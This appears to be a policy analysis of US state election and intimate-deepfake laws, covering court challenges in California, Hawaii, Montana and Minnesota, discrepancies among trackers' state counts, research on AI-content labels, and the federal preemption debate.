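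AB 2839 targeted the people who made and shared deepfakes. The plaintiffs included Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, and the Babylon Bee, a satirical site. Mendez found that the law restricted speech based on its content, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available.

California argued that AB 2839 covered only content falsely presented as an authentic record, and that it resembled long-accepted laws against defamation and fraud. Mendez disagreed, because only people who were actually harmed can sue for defamation, and fraud requires that someone relied on the lie, while AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". He also found the law biased by viewpoint because it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one.

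Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The state's evidence included the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that appeared to come from Joe Biden and told people not to vote. But he found that the state hadn't shown that existing defamation law, fact-checking, public education and other milder measures would fail. He also suggested that California could write a narrower law, covering only speech that actually causes voter interference or intimidation, or only false statements about matters such as the time and place of voting.

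The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down Hawaii's Act 191 on 30 January 2026 for similar reasons, in another case brought by the Babylon Bee. The state argued that the Act covered only ads that plainly appealed for votes, but the court refused to read that limit into it. The state's lawyer conceded that the Act could apply to a private message seen by one person.

Hawaii's defence was weakest on the alternatives to a ban. The state said that education would work less well, but its own expert agreed that better media literacy helps people spot political deepfakes. The expert's main reservation was cost, and the Supreme Court has held that a state can't sacrifice speech for efficiency. The judge also found the Act too vague, because speakers had to guess whether a post created a "risk" of changing votes.

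For other states, the most important part of both rulings is how they treat labels. California wanted the judge to treat its disclaimer like a campaign finance disclosure, which courts review less strictly. Mendez applied strict scrutiny instead. He found that the required text would often fill the whole screen, and wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". The Hawaii judge quoted that line and also treated the disclaimer as a restriction on content.

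If other courts agree, many of the 28 disclosure laws are vulnerable. A law that requires a short notice on paid campaign ads is more likely to survive a challenge than AB 2839, because it burdens less speech and has little effect on comedians, but Mendez's reasoning isn't limited to comedy. Maryland's prohibition law may be easier to defend than some disclosure laws, since its harm requirement brings it closer to the narrow law he described. Its main weakness is that it doesn't define "harm".

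### How many laws are still in force

Axios, citing NCSL, reported in August 2026 that 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect and that courts had permanently enjoined California's and Hawaii's. That count is most likely the source of the 29-state figure that Curi and Deehan reported the same month.

It also means that NCSL's total of 31 includes Hawaii. Public Citizen and Ballotpedia each count 31 states without Hawaii, so even though the totals match, at least one state on their lists must be missing from NCSL's.

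The figure of 29 may be slightly too low because California may still have an election deepfake law it can enforce. The state enacted three in September 2024, and the two California orders cover only two of them. A California law that took partial effect in August 2026 also requires disclosures on AI-generated images in general, and Hawaii has banned the use of deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent.

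On 16 September 2026, after NCSL's count, Judge Susan Watters found that Montana's 2025 law probably failed strict scrutiny. Accountability in State Government, a political committee, had sent out flyers with photos of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under the law, and the Commissioner of Political Practices opened an investigation, according to *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* on AI Challenge Watch, a lawyer's case tracker. The committee sued, and Watters ruled even though the commissioner had said that he would dismiss the complaints.

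Her order protects only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. It lets them run the ads they had planned for the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The law remains in effect for everyone else, but any other group that wants to run similar ads can now cite the ruling.

### Minnesota's laws survive, so far

Minnesota's election law has stayed in force since 2023, although it looks more open to legal challenge than Hawaii's because it has criminal penalties and labelling a deepfake is no defence. The courts have yet to decide whether it is constitutional.

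Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued in September 2024. The trial judge found that Kohls lacked standing (an injury that would entitle him to sue) because his videos were labeled "parody" and the law therefore didn't cover them. Kohls also argued that the law would cost him income by discouraging viewers from sharing his work. The appeals court called this an unsupported assumption, in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

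Franson did have standing because she had reshared the Harris video without a label. But Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction. She had also voted for the law. The appeals court upheld the denial of the injunction on 9 February 2026.

One of the state's experts on deepfakes submitted a declaration that cited a nonexistent journal article generated by ChatGPT, and the trial judge excluded the declaration.

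X Corp., which owns the social network X, has brought a separate challenge. In December 2025 a judge denied its request for an early ruling because the company hadn't shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). The judge doubted that X would ever act with the recklessness needed to violate the law, according to FindLaw. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state asked the court to dismiss the new version, again for lack of standing (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

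Timing also helped Minnesota defend its ban on nudification tools. The state enacted the ban in May 2026, but the AI company xAI didn't sue until five days before it took effect on 1 August. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank declined to put the ban on hold. He took xAI's delay in suing as a strong sign that the company didn't face irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

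A guest on MPR News (2026) thought that Minnesota had a stronger case here than California had with its election law, because intimate images are much further from protected political speech. That seems right, since the judges in California and Hawaii relied heavily on the special protection of political speech. They also relied on the value of answering false speech with true speech, but a fact-check does little to help someone whose face appears in a fake nude image.

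### Undisclosed ads and the effect of labels

By early September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI in the midterm campaign. They accounted for nearly $80 million in spending, and about seven in ten carried no AI disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association article.

The count of about 115 includes any use of AI, such as a generated background, while the state laws generally concern deceptive depictions of people, so it is not a count of violations. According to NCSL's August figures, 21 states had no enforceable election deepfake law. Even in a state with a law, an ad may be exempt because it ran outside the period the law covers or, as in Louisiana, because it concerns a candidate for Congress. Estimating compliance would require checking each ad against the law of the state where it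 ran.

The laws also work best on people who were already likely to obey them. NCSL (2024) noted that parties, campaigns and advertisers might follow the rules, but malicious actors trying to confuse voters would remain a threat.

Labels have mixed effects. The Kansas Press Association article describes a 2025 study that tested warning labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. People who saw labels were less likely to believe the claims in the posts. But labels that only identified the content as AI-generated, which is roughly what many disclosure laws require, did little to change how willing people were to share or otherwise engage with it. The experiments measured what people said they would do with a post, so they don't show whether labels change votes.

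Labels can also make people doubt true information. In another study the article cites, people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate.

Kuckuk gave Vermont lawmakers a similarly cautious view in April 2025. In his slides for NCSL, he described the effects of labels as small and dependent on wording, and warned that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. If so, campaigns that leave the label off gain an advantage over those that comply, unless someone enforces the law.

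## How the counts are used in policy debate

The Vermont committee that heard Kuckuk's caution about labels was considering S.23, a bill on deepfakes in elections. In *Deepfakes in Elections*, their slides for the April 2025 briefing, Underhill and Kuckuk also told members that 23 states had adopted such laws within a few years, a pace they called fast. They said that campaigns weren't using deepfakes much yet and that nobody was sure what administrative work the laws would require. Supporters of S.23 could have cited the number of states, while opponents could have cited most of the other points.

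Hooshidary and Kuckuk (2024) were just as cautious in *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an NCSL paper in the committee's files. They wrote that some states might not need a new law because existing law might already cover the conduct. Their example was New Hampshire, which had no AI election law when the fake Biden robocalls went out. The state charged the consultant behind them with 13 counts of voter suppression and 13 of impersonating a candidate.

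The example is weaker than it was. A jury acquitted the consultant of every state charge in June 2025, according to Powers Gardner and Cleland. His defence had argued that the laws didn't apply because the national party hadn't sanctioned the primary and Biden wasn't a declared candidate on the ballot.

Neither document shows what the committee thought of the figures. The same is true in Utah, where the Government Operations Interim Committee heard a shorter version of the briefing on 18 June 2025. In *Deepfakes in Elections*, Kuckuk (2025) listed 25 states, adding Montana and Nevada to the April list. (Both sets of slides list Idaho twice and omit Indiana, so the totals are right only if the second Idaho should be Indiana.) Utah already had a law, so its lawmakers had no reason to worry about falling behind other states. Kuckuk dropped the slide on label research and added one on a proposed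 federal moratorium on state AI laws.

A Montana legislative committee added AI to its study of election security in January 2024, and in March its members asked for examples of statutes and recent bills. *Regulating the Use of AI in Elections* (Power, 2024), a staff memo from May, gave them a table of ten AI-era laws. The first source it lists is NCSL's elections page.

The memo's count was already too low, because its table omitted the election deepfake laws that Idaho and Wisconsin had enacted in March 2024. But the committee had asked for models, and the ten laws in the table were plenty for that purpose.

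Montana enacted its own law the next year. Eight of the ten laws in Power's table allow deepfakes that carry a notice, and NCSL puts Montana's in the same group. This is the strongest evidence in the record that NCSL's tracking shaped a statute, but it does not prove it, because the sponsors could have found the same model in another state's code. A federal judge later found Montana's law probably unconstitutional, which the sponsors could not have predicted from a list of other states' laws.

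### Massachusetts and the charge of reflex

In August 2026, Curi and Deehan used the state count to argue that Massachusetts was lagging. Their figure of 29 states comes from NCSL, which they credit on their map.

The Massachusetts House had passed two bills in February, almost unanimously. One would ban maliciously deceptive campaign media within 90 days of an election, and the other would require labels on AI-generated political ads. The Senate had not acted on either. Meanwhile, a Republican rival of Governor Maura Healey had run an Instagram ad with an AI clone of her voice.

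The count shows that Massachusetts is in the minority and that legislatures of very different politics have passed such laws. It is much weaker evidence that Massachusetts voters are worse protected, because in 26 of the 29 states the law would generally let a campaign run a cloned voice if the ad carried a label. The headline refers to states that "ban" political deepfakes, but only three of the 29 do.

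"Lagging" also doesn't fit Massachusetts well, because the state had a law that expired in February 2025. A count taken in January 2025 would have put it ahead of more than half the states.

The agreement of 29 legislatures would be a good reason for Massachusetts to follow if each had studied the problem and reached the same answer. But the count doesn't show whether they did or whether most copied the first few, in which case the later ones would add little support.

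Powers Gardner and Cleland suspect something like the second. They described a "reflex now sweeping statehouses: define the technology, then ban it" and said it had reached 31 states. They link to a July article in the Arizona Capitol Times for the number, but it most likely came indirectly from NCSL, whose total is 31. Ballotpedia counted 33 states that had ever enacted such a law.

These critics object first to how the laws define AI. A narrow definition lets a bad actor avoid the law by switching tools, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. They would rather punish conduct, such as impersonating a candidate or lying about when to vote, whatever tool the person used. They would also require proof of intent to deceive voters, limit the rules to the period just before voting, and apply them to campaigns and paid consultants instead of everyone who shares a clip.

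NCSL's research supports this argument better than the number 31 does. Hooshidary and Kuckuk found that Michigan and California use the same term, but Michigan requires the media to be AI-generated while California doesn't mention technology. Texas's 2019 law covers only video, which leaves its application to audio and images unclear. They also worried that definitions in Idaho and Washington name generative adversarial networks, just one of several techniques for making fakes. However, both definitions also include "or other digital technology", which should cover the rest.

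The count of 31 states is weak evidence that legislatures reflexively turn to bans, because NCSL classes 28 of those states' laws as disclosure laws. Powers Gardner and Cleland themselves prefer disclosure to prohibition where disclosure is enough. They want the same transparency rules for every ad, so their objection to the 28 would have to be that many apply only to AI or altered media. The Texas law, which they present as a better model, is one of the three prohibitions.

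How quickly states adopted deepfake laws doesn't prove that legislators acted without thinking. Idaho's sponsors went through four drafts in under six weeks, and Montana's lawmakers asked for examples a year before they legislated. Evidence of carelessness would have to come from comparing bill texts for copied wording and checking committee records for missing debate.

A third use of the counts is to measure success. CAID runs its own tracker of state AI bills and draws partly on NCSL's data. Its report *Deepfakes and the Law* calls election deepfake laws the "clearest policy success story" in its field. By success it means that bills passed, which does not show whether voters see fewer deceptive ads. The report also says that lawmakers in Indiana and Michigan have introduced no deepfake bills, but both states have enacted election deepfake laws, which its keyword search evidently missed.

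### A thousand bills

Larger counts appear in the debate over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In May 2025 the House was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. NCSL (2025) opposed it in a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In its press release, NCSL said lawmakers in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico had introduced about 550 AI bills that session. It cited the figure to show that states were "at the forefront" and that Congress should leave them free to act. Congress dropped the moratorium, and NCSL opposed preemption again in December 2025.

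By then the other side of the debate was citing a larger number. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (11 December 2025) stated that legislatures had introduced "over 1,000 different AI bills, creating a patchwork of rules". It gives no source for the figure, which could plausibly have come from NCSL's list of 1,033 AI bills for 2025, but MultiState and a law firm were also publishing trackers at the time.

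Whatever its origin, the figure can't support the sentence it appears in, because a bill that dies creates no rules for companies to follow. The word "different" is also doubtful, since one proposal can have several bill numbers, as in Idaho. NCSL's 550 has the same weaknesses as evidence that states are governing AI well, though it does show that legislators were active.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy non-profit, sorted NCSL's 1,033 bills by whether they would place obligations on industry. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) reported that 69.9% would not. That figure is a share of the 980 bills in their chart, which shows 295 with industry obligations and 685 without. The other 53 bills are unexplained.

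The finding holds despite the 53 missing bills. The share of bills in the supposed patchwork that placed no obligations on AI companies would be 66% if all 53 imposed obligations and 71% if none did. Many of the bills without obligations concerned matters such as government agencies' own use of AI or studies of the technology.

Roughly 46 bills (4.5% of the total) dealt with elections, and about 31 (3%) dealt with sexual images of children. Other deepfake bills probably sit in a larger category for criminal uses of AI. Gluck and colleagues excluded election bills and updates to criminal statutes from their own tracker because such bills are less likely to bind companies that develop or deploy AI. That tracker had 210 bills from 42 states. Of those that directly affected the private sector, 11 had become law by October 2025 and nine awaited a governor's decision.

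Supporters of preemption can fairly reply that even a few state laws may cause problems. A company that sells nationwide has to follow California's rules whatever the other 49 states do, and 295 bills with industry obligations are a lot to monitor even if most fail. The 29 election deepfake laws in effect are better evidence of a patchwork than a thousand bills. An advertiser running the same ad nationwide faces different time periods and label requirements. But this burden falls mainly on campaigns and the people who make their ads, while the federal proposals mostly aim to relieve AI developers.

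### Whether preemption would reach deepfake laws

As of 29 November 2026, Congress had passed no statute that broadly overrides state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The main attempts to override those laws had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

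None of the main proposals exempts deepfake laws by name. The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a legislative proposal to preempt them. The proposal had to exempt child safety laws, which would presumably protect bans on sexual deepfakes of children, but not laws against election deepfakes or intimate deepfakes of adults. The exemption applies only to the White House's proposal to Congress, so it doesn't stop the task force from suing over child safety laws.

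Election disclosure laws are the more exposed of the two. The order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force AI developers or "deployers" to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A campaign that makes an ad with AI might count as a deployer, and judges in California and Hawaii have already treated compulsory labels as restrictions on speech. Commerce's list was due on 11 March 2026. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reported on 27 March that the department had not yet published it.

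The nonbinding March framework recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens but preserve states' general authority to protect public health and safety (their police powers). Most criminal laws on intimate deepfakes should be safe under that wording. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools is less safe, because the framework would also restrict states' ability to hold AI developers liable for what other people do with their systems. The framework also recommends a federal rule on AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness, which could overlap with state laws on both kinds of deepfake.

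The bills in Congress have become narrower. A June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, concerns catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the only new state obligations on developers it would block are those for transparency about those risks, independent audits and incident reports. It would preserve general laws, laws protecting minors and rules on how people use AI. Almost all deepfake laws govern use, so the bill would not block them.

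A further revision in November would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Curi and Deehan reported in August that Democrats planned to push a federal law on election deepfakes if they won the House, and they take control of it in January 2027. Such a law could affect the state laws more than any of the AI preemption bills, depending on whether it sets a minimum standard or replaces them.

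### NCSL as counter and advocate

NCSL counts state laws and also lobbies Congress to protect states' power to make them. It discloses both roles on one slide in its briefings for lawmakers.

There are grounds for suspicion about the counts, because a high number helps NCSL argue that states are already dealing with AI. Its May 2025 release supported that argument with a count of bills introduced, which is far larger than the count of bills enacted. The 2024 list is broad, and NCSL's early inclusion of Wisconsin put its state count one above other trackers'. In Utah, a month after NCSL had denounced the moratorium, Kuckuk's slide described the moratorium's terms neutrally and didn't mention NCSL's opposition, though he may have mentioned it aloud.

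However, anyone can check a bill number, and NCSL's state totals agree closely with Public Citizen's and Ballotpedia's. It is also unclear whether inflating the count would help NCSL, since the White House cited a large number of bills as its reason to override the states.

NCSL is also interested in states' power to legislate, which a state uses just as much when it decides against a deepfake law. Its staff told Vermont lawmakers that labels might not work and gave them a paper suggesting that existing laws might be enough. An organisation trying to increase the number of deepfake laws would be very unlikely to do that.

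The risk of bias is small in the individual entries and the state count, but larger in the choice of which total to put in a press release. A legislator can rely on NCSL for whether Idaho enacted H 664. But when NCSL tells Congress in a letter that states have introduced 550 bills, that figure doesn't show how many passed.
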